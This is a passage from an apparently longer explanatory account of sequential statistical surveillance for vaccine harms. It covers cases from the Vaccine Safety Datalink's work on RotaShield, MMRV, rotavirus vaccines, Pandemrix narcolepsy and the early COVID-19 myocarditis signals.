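The researchers followed each infant for four weeks after a dose. At the New York background rate, 2,589 doses give an expected count of only 0.1 cases. With so low an expected count, a single case cannot raise the value of Wald's formula above 1.4 for any choice of r, so the signal probably needed at least two cases.

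Luck must have helped the system detect the problem after only 2,589 doses. If RotaShield caused one extra case per 10,000 doses, that many doses would cause an average of about a quarter of a case. Including background cases, the chance of seeing two or more cases by then is only about 5%, and it is still only about 13% if the vaccine caused one extra case per 5,000 doses. With a different group of infants, the same system would usually have needed many more doses.

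A replay of past data with a known result can show that the files link up, that the calculation runs every week and that a large risk produces a signal. It is weaker evidence of how fast the system would detect the next harm, because the researchers already knew which vaccine to test, which illness to look for and roughly when it appeared. That advantage was modest for RotaShield, since intussusception was on the package insert from the start. The health plans had also had years to complete the records, whereas live data would have been missing recent diagnoses. One replay of a harmful vaccine also cannot show how often the system would raise false alarms about harmless ones.

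The team's other test case was more useful for finding faults. In the 1990s American doctors switched from the whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (pertussis) to an acellular version, which contains purified parts of the whooping cough bacterium. Trials had led the researchers to expect fewer fever-related seizures after the acellular vaccine, but the replay initially showed more.

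The researchers examined each plan's raw data and found that recorded seizure rates had risen over time, most likely because the plans had become better at collecting diagnoses. Most whole-cell doses came from the earlier years and most acellular doses from the later ones, so the acellular vaccine appeared to cause seizures that the plans would have failed to record earlier.

This can reverse a result. Suppose the old vaccine is followed by 20 seizures per 100,000 doses and the new one by 10. If the plans recorded 40% of seizures when the old vaccine was in use and 90% when the new one was, their files would show 8 per 100,000 for the old vaccine and 9 for the new. Once Davis and colleagues controlled for the time trend, the acellular vaccine had the lower risk. They had been able to spot the error because they already knew what result to expect, which nobody would know for a new vaccine.

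### Two verdicts on one vaccine

The team ran into the next problem when it began monitoring a new combination vaccine for children at one of the plans. The researchers had little idea how large any risk might be, so they ran Wald's test twice, once for a rate ratio of 1.2 and once for 2, and got opposite results.

Davis's explanation was that the true rate ratio might be about 1.2. Data with that ratio fit a 20% increase better than no increase, but fit no increase better than a doubling. With 180 cases observed and 150 expected, the formula gives 180 ln 1.2 − 0.2 × 150 = 2.8 for a 20% increase, just above the upper limit. For a doubling, it gives 180 ln 2 − 150 = −25, far below the lower limit. Investigators could therefore declare the same vaccine risky or safe depending on the size of increase they had chosen to test for before seeing any data.

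When Davis described the episode itself, he reversed the results given in his explanation, reporting a signal from the test for a doubling and no increase from the test for a 20% increase. The same data cannot produce both results, because they favour a doubling over no increase only if observed cases exceed expected cases by more than 44%, while a 10% excess is enough to favour a 20% increase. His explanation is mathematically sound, so the description is probably a slip.

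A poor choice of r can also delay a signal. If five cases occur when 0.5 are expected, a test for a tenfold increase gives 7.0, well above the limit, while a test for a 20% increase gives only 0.8.

### Kulldorff's maximised test

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard Medical School, removed the need to choose a rate ratio in advance. His maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, uses whichever rate ratio above 1 best fits the data so far. He presented it at the VSD's annual meeting in May 2006.

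For counts of rare independent events, which follow the Poisson distribution, the best-fitting rate ratio is simply c/m. Substituting it for r in Wald's formula gives

log-likelihood ratio = c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

If c is no larger than m, there is no excess and analysts set the value to zero.

Fitting the rate ratio to the data always gives a test statistic at least as high as fixing the ratio beforehand, so Wald's limits no longer control the false-alarm rate and the maximised test needs its own thresholds. These depend on how long monitoring may last, which analysts set in advance as a maximum expected number of cases. Kulldorff and Silva published exact thresholds for an overall false-alarm chance of 5% in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015). The threshold is 2.85 if monitoring ends at one expected case, 3.30 at five, 3.63 at 20 and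 4.32 at 1,000. It rises because a signal is more likely to occur by chance the longer monitoring lasts.

Suppose one case is expected and four have occurred. The log-likelihood ratio is 4 ln 4 − 3, or about 2.55, which is below even the lowest of those thresholds, so weekly monitoring produces no signal. Chance alone would produce four or more cases only 1.9% of the time, so the result would have been significant if the analyst had planned a single test. A fifth case raises the value to 5 ln 5 − 4, or about 4.05, which produces a signal whether the limit is one expected case or five.

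How many cases it takes depends on how early they occur. With a limit of five expected cases and a threshold of 3.30, the requirements are:

| Observed cases | Signal if the expected count is below | Rate ratio at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 2.6 |

A single case can trigger a signal if it comes early enough, but one case is seldom a good reason to raise an alarm. Some VSD analysts had informally required two or three cases. Kulldorff and Silva calculated thresholds that account for such a minimum, and found that requiring three or four cases usually made the test more likely to detect a real harm and quicker to do so. Ruling out signals from one or two cases allows a lower threshold once more cases have occurred.

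The maximum length of monitoring matters more for small risks than for large ones. With a limit of five expected cases, the test has a 99% chance of detecting a fourfold risk but only a 45% chance of detecting a doubling. A limit of 20 raises the chance of detecting a doubling to 92%, and the signal comes, on average, when about seven cases are expected. Kulldorff and Silva considered the extra monitoring worthwhile because running an established system for a few more months costs little, while a late signal means more people are harmed.

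Repeated testing can require more data than a single test. *Sequential and SequentialDesign* (Maro, Fireman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a comparison between two equal-sized groups, designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk. A single test at the end requires 78 cases across the two groups. Testing after every case may require as many as 112, but it signals after 44 on average.

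The test also assumes that analysts know the expected count exactly. An estimate based on a few past cases is uncertain, as with the range of 5 to 16 for RotaShield. Statisticians later developed a conditional version of the test that accounts for this uncertainty, and *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) provided exact thresholds for it.

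### RotaShield again, with the new test

Lieu and colleagues applied the maximised sequential probability ratio test retrospectively to RotaShield data, comparing intussusception cases in infants under eight months with the number expected from past rates. They set surveillance to end once five cases were expected, if no signal had appeared by then. The log-likelihood ratio crossed the signal threshold of 3.3 after the 16th week of surveillance, in May 1999.

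That was much less impressive than a signal after 2,589 doses, but closer to what one could normally expect from the system. If RotaShield caused one extra case per 10,000 doses, nearly all within a week, the rate ratio in that week would be about 11. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, a tenfold risk produces a signal, on average, when 0.26 cases are expected. At the New York background rate, that takes about 27,000 doses.

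The VSD plans then covered about 1.7% of American children under six. If their members received RotaShield at the same rate as other infants, doctors nationwide would have given about 1.6 million doses by the time the plans had given 27,000. Wyeth estimated that 1.5 million doses had been given by 1 June 1999. Weekly testing would therefore probably have raised a signal only after most of the infants who ever received RotaShield had been vaccinated.

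A signal in May would have come six to eleven weeks before the CDC advised postponing vaccination, but at about the same time as the VAERS reports that prompted its investigation, so the CDC would have gained little warning time. It would, however, have had a measure of excess cases relative to a known number of doses, which it otherwise lacked until the larger studies in the autumn. The VSD would have needed to cover a larger share of the country's children to produce such a signal when fewer infants had been exposed.

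### Past rates or present patients

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) launched rapid cycle analysis in 2005, with records from health plans covering more than 8.8 million people, nearly 3% of the US population, according to its *Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA)*. One of the first vaccines it monitored was a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. Lieu and colleagues used that vaccine to compare two sources for the expected number of cases.

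For the historical comparison, the researchers used the Poisson version of the test, with an expected count based on earlier years' rates. For the concurrent comparison, they used adolescents who had preventive check-ups through the plans over the same period without receiving the vaccine. They counted illnesses in the 42 days after each vaccination or check-up.

With one check-up matched to each vaccination, a case is equally likely to occur in the vaccinated group or the control group if the vaccine has no effect. If all n cases occur among the vaccinated, the log-likelihood ratio is n ln 2. For facial paralysis, the threshold for a signal was 2.89, so with no control cases, a signal would have required five vaccinated cases. Two early cases among the vaccinated and none among the controls gave a value of 1.39, and a third vaccinated case raised it to 2.08. Then a case occurred among the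 controls and the value fell to 0.52. By week 44 there were four cases in each group and the value was zero.

Historical data can give an answer sooner. By week 12, one case of thrombocytopenia, a low platelet count, had occurred among the vaccinated, compared with 0.083 expected from past rates. A second case would have raised the test statistic to 4.45, above the threshold of 2.86. In the matched comparison, two cases among the vaccinated and none among the controls would have given only 1.39. Years of past records already show that the illness is rare, but analysts using a concurrent comparator have to estimate its rate from a small control group.

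Comparisons with past rates can mislead when those rates change, as the whooping cough replay showed. If doctors start diagnosing an illness more often, or health plans change how they code it, the vaccine may seem to cause the increase. A falling rate can hide a real harm. Past rates are especially hard to use for influenza vaccines, because both vaccination and many of the illnesses analysts look for vary by season and from year to year. Using a comparison group followed over the same period largely removes the problem, because both groups are subject to the same trends.

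Suitable controls can be hard to find, though. When Lieu and colleagues required controls of the same age and sex from the same plan and week, about half the vaccinations had no match. They relaxed the rules in steps, first allowing two years' difference in age and eight weeks' difference in timing, then a nearby plan, then either sex, and finally any plan. This matched 99% of vaccinations, but less closely. When nearly every child receives an infant vaccine at two, four and six months, very few unvaccinated children may be available as controls.

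The controls may also have been less healthy than the vaccinated adolescents to begin with, which could hide a harm from the vaccine. In the first 106 weeks, 12 seizures followed vaccination and 20 followed check-ups, although nobody expected the vaccine to prevent seizures. (The paper's discussion contradicts its results by describing this difference in the opposite direction.) The difference could also be due to chance. If each of the 32 seizures were equally likely to fall in either group, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five.

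Gandhi and colleagues suggested, for rare illnesses, using historical rates early on, when speed matters most, and preferring concurrent comparators wherever there are enough people. They also advised checking past rates for trends before monitoring starts.

### Choosing what to look for

Rapid cycle analysis tests only the outcomes researchers select. For the meningococcal vaccine, Lieu and colleagues chose illnesses that were serious, were clearly defined, could plausibly result from vaccination and had already appeared in passive reports. They excluded vague complaints such as dizziness because poorly defined outcomes had caused false signals in pilot work. They added seizures and thrombocytopenia to test the system, though they did not expect the vaccine to cause either.

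Each of these requirements reduces false alarms, but together they mean that someone else must notice an unexpected harm before the system can look for it. The weekly counts are also too sparse to show whether a vaccine caused the harm. If a signal appeared, Lieu and colleagues planned to check whether cases clustered in the days after vaccination, compare results across health plans, read the medical charts and, if necessary, begin a separate study. They estimated that the system could detect harms affecting between one in 1,000 and about one in 50,000 people.

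## Vaccine harms found and missed, 2006 to 2019

Over three years, the VSD's weekly tests of five vaccines raised ten signals. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that investigators dismissed nine of them. The tenth, for the combined measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) vaccine, MMRV, led to a change in national advice.

### Seizures after MMRV

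Merck's MMRV vaccine combined in one injection the MMR and varicella vaccines that children had previously received separately. The FDA licensed it in September 2005, and ACIP at first preferred it to separate injections. The trials had already shown more fever after MMRV. *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine* (Marin, Broder and colleagues, 2010) reports that 21.5% of children had a temperature of 39°C or more after a first dose of MMRV, compared with 14.9% after separate injections. Fever can trigger seizures in young children, but only 4,497 children in those trials received MMRV, and later estimates imply about two extra seizures among them. Even a pooled analysis of trials, *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children*, found no significant difference in febrile seizures.

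Fevers after MMRV led the VSD team to monitor for seizures. From 2007 it tested six outcomes every week in children aged 12 to 23 months, comparing seizures in the 42 days after MMRV with the number expected from earlier rates after MMR. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) reported a signal based on about 43,000 doses given between February 2006 and August 2007. According to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, ACIP heard the results on 27 February 2008 and dropped its preference for the combined vaccine.

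That was almost two and a half years after licensing. The health plans covered about 3% of the US population. If other children received MMRV at the same rate as the plans' members, doctors had given about 1.4 million doses by August 2007, causing roughly 600 extra seizures. Merck had stopped supplying the vaccine in July 2007 because of a manufacturing problem, but clinics evidently still had stock, since the plans recorded about 40,000 more first doses by October 2008.

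The 42-day window made the excess harder to detect, because nearly all of it fell between days 7 and 10, around the time the measles vaccine virus multiplies fastest. Merck's own study compared 31,298 children given MMRV with the same number given separate injections. In days 5 to 12, the MMRV group had 7.0 febrile seizures per 10,000 children and the other group had 3.2, a rate ratio of 2.2. Over days 0 to 30, the figures were 14 and 13, and the rate ratio fell to 1.1. Because the whole month includes about four times as many background seizures as the eight days, detecting the same excess over the month would take about four times as many doses.

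Klein and colleagues then compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received separate injections. In days 7 to 10 after vaccination, the rate ratio for febrile seizures was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). MMRV caused an estimated 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses, or one per 2,300.

Many of the comparison children had been vaccinated years earlier, so a change in how doctors recorded seizures could have distorted the result. The researchers therefore compared how each group's seizures were divided between days 7 to 10 and days 43 to 180, since a change in recording should affect both periods alike. This comparison still gave a ratio of 1.92. Chart review confirmed 94% of the seizures, a high proportion for diagnosis codes, probably because the team had counted only those treated in emergency departments and hospitals.

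The decision was easier than the one about RotaShield, because separate injections gave the same protection. Febrile seizures are also common and usually harmless. About one child in 25 has one by the age of five, and more than 90% of those children never develop epilepsy. In June 2009 ACIP recommended separate injections for the first dose in children under four unless a parent preferred MMRV. For the second dose it went back to preferring the combined vaccine, because the VSD had found one febrile seizure in days 7 to 10 after MMRV among 84,653 children aged four to six.

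ACIP reconsidered MMRV in September 2025, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced all its members. It voted eight to three to recommend separate MMR and chickenpox injections through age three, according to HHS's *ACIP Recommends Standalone Chickenpox Vaccination in Toddlers* (2025), and the CDC adopted the recommendation the following month. By then, only about 15% of children were receiving MMRV as their first dose, according to ASTHO's *Downstream Effects of CDC Adopting ACIP Recommendations for COVID-19 and MMRV Vaccines*.

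### The nine false signals

Chance cannot explain most of the other nine signals. The VSD monitored five to seven outcomes for each of the five vaccines, or 25 to 35 tests in all. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, the team should have expected one or two false alarms.

Yih and colleagues listed the other causes: imprecise background rates, changes in coding or in the true frequency of an illness, unsuitable comparison groups, other differences between the groups, and wrong diagnosis codes. Coding was a particular problem for historical comparisons. Between 2001 and 2009, doctors in the VSD plans entered more and more diagnosis codes per visit, and the number jumped at some sites when coding policies changed. An expected count based on earlier years would be too low.

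This kind of error is more likely to produce a false signal as data accumulate. Suppose doctors record 40% more cases than expected after a harmless vaccine because they now record cases more often. When 10 cases are expected and 14 are recorded, the test statistic is 0.7. When 100 are expected and 140 are recorded, it is 7.1, well above the threshold of 4.32 for monitoring that may run to 1,000 expected cases.

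Investigators therefore had to check each signal by other means. They looked for clustering in the days after vaccination, since seizures caused by MMRV bunch together while a coding change spreads extra cases across the whole window. They also adjusted for differences between the groups and read medical charts. These checks kept the nine false signals from becoming public alarms. Yih and colleagues said the team had corrected some causes of the false signals, but others would affect any active surveillance system.

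It is hard to say whether later systems did better. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2016), in *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using electronic health records*, found 31 studies, 23 of them American. Of 49 analyses in those studies, 12 did not mention any control for confounding (differences between the compared groups that could produce a false result). In the later review by Gandhi and colleagues, all of them Pfizer employees, 12 of the 18 studies looked for signals without reporting a more rigorous follow-up study, so their signals cannot simply be classified as true or false.

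Gandhi and colleagues cited the shingles vaccine Shingrix as an example of how early results can mislead. Weekly monitoring first showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which later data did not support. But Goud, Lufkin and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Recombinant Zoster Vaccine in Medicare Beneficiaries*, still estimated about three extra cases per million doses, and the FDA added a warning to the label that year. Early signals tend to exaggerate a risk, even when the risk is real, because the count is most likely to cross the threshold for a signal when chance has added a few cases.

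### Guillain-Barré reports after Menactra

The VSD had also dealt with Guillain-Barré syndrome in 2005, soon after the FDA licensed Menactra, the meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. By the end of September, VAERS had five reports of the syndrome in teenagers who had received the vaccine, and the manufacturer had distributed about 2.5 million doses. At a background rate of one to two cases per 100,000 person-years, three to six people would coincidentally develop the syndrome within six weeks of that many doses. Five reports were therefore not clearly more than expected, but VAERS might have missed other cases.

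Weekly VSD monitoring showed no signal then or over the following weeks. Davis counted this as a success because it reassured federal agencies and vaccination continued, but he acknowledged that the number of vaccinated people was still small and that a much larger study was needed.

The result could exclude little, as a rough calculation shows. If the plans gave 3% of the distributed doses, they gave about 75,000. By the rule of three, even zero cases among that many recipients would be compatible with a risk of up to 40 per million. In October 2006, the CDC analysed 17 VAERS reports and estimated an excess of 1.25 cases per million doses, about one-thirtieth of that limit. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused about 0.1 cases among 75,000 recipients. Gandhi and colleagues did not mention this limitation when they wrote that the VSD had reported no association.

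The CDC kept recommending Menactra because the possible excess was tiny and meningococcal disease can kill within a day. A larger study, *Risk of Guillain-Barré Syndrome after Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccination* (Velentgas, Amato and colleagues, 2012), later found no confirmed case within six weeks among about 1.4 million vaccinated people. Its upper limit for the excess was 1.5 per million doses. This ruled out a risk many times larger than the CDC's estimate, which the early VSD data could not do, but it did not rule out the estimate itself.

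### Intussusception after RotaTeq and Rotarix

The FDA licensed Merck's rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in February 2006 and GSK's, Rotarix, in April 2008. After RotaShield, everyone knew to watch for intussusception.

By the end of September 2006, Merck had distributed 1,786,476 doses of RotaTeq. The CDC expected 30.7 cases of intussusception within 21 days of that many doses, but VAERS had received only four reports, according to MDedge's *Intussusception Rates With Rotateq Are Lower Than Expected*. Even if VAERS received only 47% of cases, as it had for RotaShield, it should have had about 14 reports. It is more likely that doctors had not yet given many of the distributed doses, or had reported fewer cases than the CDC assumed, than that RotaTeq protected against intussusception. Because the expected number of reports was so uncertain, the comparison could not reveal or exclude a small risk.

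The VSD could count doses actually given. *Real-Time Surveillance to Assess Risk of Intussusception* (Belongia, Irving and colleagues, 2010) reported the first two years of weekly monitoring. *Risk of Intussusception Following Administration of a Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccine in US Infants* (Shui, Baggs and colleagues, 2012) extended the count to early 2010. *Risk of Intussusception after Monovalent Rotavirus Vaccination* (Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues, 2014) added later doses and also examined Rotarix.

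| VSD analysis | Vaccine | Doses | Window | Cases observed | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongia and colleagues | RotaTeq | 207,621 | 30 days | 5 | 6.75 |
| Shui and colleagues | RotaTeq | 786,725 | 30 days | 21 | 20.9 |
| Weintraub and colleagues | RotaTeq | 1,301,810 | 7 days | 8 | 7.11 |
| Weintraub and colleagues | Rotarix | 207,955 | 7 days | 6 | 0.72 |

None of the RotaTeq counts shows an excess of intussusception, but a study for the FDA using insurance records did find one. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014) covered 1,277,556 doses of RotaTeq, including 507,874 first doses. It estimated 1.1 extra cases per 100,000 first doses in the week after vaccination (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.7), about one-ninth of the accepted risk from RotaShield.

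The small number of first doses in the VSD can explain the difference. First doses made up about 39% of all RotaTeq doses there, so the first two years of monitoring included about 81,000. If the FDA study's estimate is right, RotaTeq would have caused an average of 0.9 extra cases among those infants, with a 41% chance of causing none. Even a perfect comparison could not have detected so small an increase. Shui and colleagues estimated an upper limit of one extra case per 65,287 first doses, or 1.5 per 100,000, which does not rule out the FDA study's estimate.

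The largest VSD count is also compatible with a small risk. If the vaccine had caused about 5.6 extra cases among the 1.3 million doses, the expected total would have been 12.7, and chance would still produce eight or fewer about 11% of the time. Combining all three doses made the excess harder to detect, because the FDA study found an excess only after the first dose. Analysts would need about 360,000 first doses, or more than 900,000 doses in total, to expect four extra cases in the week after a first dose.

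Rotarix needed far fewer because its apparent risk was larger. Weintraub and colleagues estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 infants given both doses, but they had only six cases, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. *Intussusception Risk and Health Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccination in Mexico and Brazil* (Patel, López-Collada and colleagues, 2011) estimated a lower risk, with one extra case per 51,000 infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil. It also estimated that each year in the two countries Rotarix caused 96 extra cases of intussusception and five deaths, while preventing about 80,000 hospital stays and 1,300 deaths from diarrhoea.

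The FDA added the new evidence to Rotarix's label in September 2010 and to RotaTeq's in June 2013, more than seven years after licensing RotaTeq. ACIP continued to recommend both vaccines. Because the risk was so small, the delay exposed few infants to harm, and earlier knowledge would probably have changed the label but not the advice to vaccinate.

### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

GSK's influenza vaccine Pandemrix caused harm that was large enough to detect, but nobody was looking for it. European countries began giving the vaccine in the autumn of 2009, during the H1N1 pandemic, and about 30 million people there received it. Pandemrix contained AS03, an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response).

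In August 2010 Sweden's medicines regulator announced that doctors had reported narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleep during the day, in six teenagers after vaccination. On 24 August, about ten months after vaccination began and two weeks after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over, Finland's public health institute advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. By then doctors across Europe had given about 30 million doses, nearly all they would ever give, so the new advice could prevent very few cases.

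Doctors in Finland had noticed a rise in childhood narcolepsy that would have been obvious in a table of diagnoses. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination Campaign in Finland* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) reports 54 new cases in children under 17 in 2010, compared with about three expected from the rate in earlier years. Fifty of the 54 children had received Pandemrix before their symptoms began.

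*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence of Childhood Narcolepsy in Finland* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people aged 4 to 19. The vaccinated developed narcolepsy at 12.7 times the rate of the unvaccinated (confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8), an excess of about one case per 16,000 vaccinated. Publicity could have led parents of vaccinated children to seek a diagnosis sooner, so the main analysis covered only the period up to mid-August 2010, before most of the press coverage.

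Some researchers suspected the H1N1 virus itself, because narcolepsy also rose after the pandemic in China, where few patients had been vaccinated. Infection may well have contributed, but it does not readily explain such a large difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated Finns during the same pandemic. In England, where the vaccine was used less widely in children, Miller, Andrews and colleagues (2013) also found a roughly 14-fold increase in the odds of narcolepsy after vaccination.

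The link to narcolepsy was found late because patients first had to develop symptoms and reach a doctor who recognised them, not because too few children had been vaccinated. At one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated children, four extra cases would be expected among 64,000, compared with a background of about 0.1 in six months. In the Finnish cases, symptoms began a median of 42 days after vaccination, so a six-week risk window would have missed about half of them even if doctors had diagnosed every case immediately. Immediate diagnosis was rare because early narcolepsy can look like ordinary tiredness or a behavioural problem, and confirming it usually requires sleep tests. Before 2009, many patients had waited years for a diagnosis.

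The European regulator's list of outcomes to monitor after pandemic vaccination included Guillain-Barré syndrome and seizures but not narcolepsy. *Near Real-Time Surveillance for Influenza Vaccine Safety* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2009) described how American researchers preparing to monitor H1N1 vaccines had also chosen neurological and allergic outcomes in advance. Leite (2018), in a doctoral thesis on building a near real-time monitoring system in Britain, explained that analysts choose outcomes based on trial results, earlier versions of a vaccine or its known biology. For the pandemic vaccines, none of these had pointed to narcolepsy.

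Doctors' reports were the first sign of most drug and vaccine harms. A review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019, cited in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, found that only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data. Most of the studies behind that 2.9% were testing suspicions from other sources, such as clinical trials or individual case reports.

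## First warnings after the COVID-19 rollout, December 2020 to April 2021

Myocarditis, unlike narcolepsy in Europe in 2009, was already on the list of outcomes to monitor when US COVID-19 vaccination began in December 2020, so analysts were testing for it weekly. Clinicians in Israel and in the US military still noticed the problem first, and the CDC was reporting no signal as late as 27 April 2021, after Americans had received about 200 million doses.

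### 200 million doses in 19 weeks

The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, and US clinics gave the first doses three days later. Moderna's vaccine followed within a week. Both are mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a coronavirus protein. The FDA authorised the Janssen vaccine (often called Johnson & Johnson, after the parent company) on 27 February 2021. It carries its genetic instructions inside a modified virus.

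People had received 200 million doses by 27 April, an average of 1.5 million a day. By Wyeth's estimate, American doctors took nine months to give 1.5 million doses of RotaShield. For each week that officials waited for more data, people received about ten million more doses.

The CDC expected to need several monitoring systems at once, so it set up the COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical Work Group (VaST), part of ACIP, to compare their results. VaST first met on 16 November 2020, four weeks before the first dose. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Work Group* (Markowitz, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) is an insiders' account of its work. Every week or two, outside experts saw data from VAERS, the VSD, the FDA's own network of insurance and medical records, and the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments. They also followed results from Israel, which reached high coverage with the Pfizer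 vaccine early.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) had its weekly tests ready for the first doses, according to its slides (2023). For each illness it monitored, analysts compared people in the first 21 days after a dose with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past a dose on the same date.

Unvaccinated people would have been a poor comparison group. In a later VSD analysis of about 11 million members, people who had received a first Pfizer dose died of causes other than COVID-19 at 0.41 times the rate of unvaccinated people. The vaccine could not plausibly have prevented 59% of deaths from other causes, so the vaccinated people must have been healthier to begin with. Comparing vaccinated people with each other largely avoids that problem, but analysts have to wait three weeks before anyone can serve in the comparison group.

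The first warning came a week into the rollout, on 21 December, when VaST heard that VAERS had 21 unverified reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after 1,893,360 first doses of the Pfizer vaccine. That rate, 11.1 per million, looked higher than for other vaccines, and British doctors had reported cases too. The CDC updated its guidance for vaccination sites, and the FDA revised its warning to refer to that guidance. Passive reporting could detect the problem this quickly because 86% of the patients had their first symptoms within half an hour, so the people treating them could easily suspect the vaccine. VSD researchers later used reviewed charts to estimate the rate at about 5 per million.

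Chest pain three days after an injection is much easier to attribute to something else. None of the three manufacturers had reported myocarditis after vaccination in their trials, according to the National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025). Officials put myocarditis on the list because COVID-19 itself can inflame the heart, and because it might have been a sign that vaccination was making later infections worse. They took their case definition from the US smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003.

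### Israel's question and the American answer

In February 2021, after reports from doctors, Israel's health ministry asked every hospital to report myocarditis cases. This was active surveillance in CIOMS's broad sense of the term.

The ministry also asked the American agencies what they had seen. Their answer is in *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis*, a memo that FDA staff appear to have drafted. According to the memo, the ministry was investigating a safety signal in people aged 16 to 30 who had received the Pfizer vaccine, and had about 40 reports but had given the Americans no details.

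A search of VAERS on 23 February found 27 US cases: 6 of myocarditis, 14 of pericarditis (inflammation of the lining around the heart) and 7 of myopericarditis, which affects both. Twelve cases followed a first dose, seven followed a second, and the other eight reports did not specify which dose. Four patients had another condition that might explain the illness. The drafters calculated a rate of 0.7 reports per million doses, which they called low, and wrote that the FDA had not finally determined whether the vaccines were the cause.

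None of this answered the ministry's first question, which was how many doses Americans aged 16 to 30 had received. The drafters left that number for the CDC to fill in and calculated their rate for all ages combined.

The all-ages rate could not have revealed much. Twenty-seven cases at 0.7 per million implies about 39 million doses. The National Academies give a worldwide background rate for myocarditis of 4 to 14 cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 30 to 104 cases would occur by coincidence in the week after that many doses, but VAERS had only 13 reports involving the heart muscle. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that most cases were never reported to VAERS. The reports also lacked the pattern that later made the harm recognisable, because more followed first doses than second.

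Israel's hospitals found many more cases of myocarditis, reporting 142 after vaccination by the end of May, with the highest rate in boys and men after a second dose. According to *Myocarditis and pericarditis in individuals*, the first published account described 62 people, two of whom died; most were young men. On 1 June the health ministry said the vaccine had probably caused the cases in young men, according to the news outlet NTD's *Myocarditis higher than expected among male military members*.

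Researchers later measured the risk of myocarditis after vaccination in the records of Israel's largest health organisation. *mRNA Vaccines Against COVID-19 as Trailblazers for Other Human Infectious Diseases* describes one study in which the vaccinated and comparison groups each had 884,828 people. The vaccinated group was 3.24 times as likely as the comparison group to develop myocarditis (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 12.44). Infection with the virus raised the risk about 18-fold (3.95 to 25.12). A second study found 54 cases among more than 2.5 million vaccinated members, or 2.1 per 100,000.

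The confidence intervals are wide because myocarditis is so rare that even these records contained few cases. Both studies also averaged the risk across people aged 16 and older. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance* reports that the risk was highest in young men after the second dose, so the averages understate their risk.

### Three statements of no signal

CDC staff told ACIP on 27 January and 1 March 2021 that neither VAERS nor the VSD had shown a signal for myocarditis. The agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, said so publicly on 27 April. "We've intentionally looked for the signal," she told reporters, according to the Military.com article *CDC Says It Has Seen No 'Signals' Linking COVID Vaccines and Myocarditis*. An FDA spokeswoman had made a similar statement the day before.

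The January statement could hardly have been different, because very few young men can have had both doses by then. The programme had started with health workers and care-home residents, and the first people vaccinated were not due a second dose until January.

By late April, VAERS had received 45 reports of myocarditis since January, and the Pentagon was tracking 14 cases among military patients. But 45 is again far fewer than would be expected by coincidence. At the same background rates, 200 million doses would be followed within a week by about 150 to 540 cases. An analyst comparing those totals would have found no excess and learned mainly how few cases doctors were reporting.

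The VSD did not depend on doctors to send in reports, but its main weekly test combined all ages. If the vaccines caused 44 extra cases per million second doses in young men, roughly the rate the military later reported, and those doses made up 5% of all doses, the excess across all doses would be 2.2 per million. At a background rate of 9 per 100,000 person-years, about 5.2 coincidental cases would occur per million doses within a 21-day window. The excess would reach three standard deviations of that background only after nearly 10 million doses. The VSD's health plans, which covered about 3% of the population, would have given about 6 million by 27 April.

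If analysts had tested young men separately, about 90,000 second doses would have been enough to expect four extra cases of myocarditis. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) showed an excess in June, when analysts looked at younger members alone.

"No signal" was therefore true in April, but it meant only that no test had crossed its threshold. The tests could not have ruled out a risk as large as the one the military was about to describe. Nine weeks had passed since the VAERS search for Israel, and Americans had received well over 100 million doses in that time. Critics later faulted the agencies for this delay.

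### The military's 23 cases

Military clinicians first learned of a few myocarditis cases in early February, Margaret Ryan of the Defense Health Agency said in the interview *More Myocarditis Cases Than Expected in Young Men*. The patients were young men with chest pain a few days after a second dose. More cases appeared as more young people became eligible for second doses, and by late April there were 23. Jay Montgomery of Walter Reed, a military hospital, published the cases with Ryan and other colleagues on 29 June in *Myocarditis Following Immunization With mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021).

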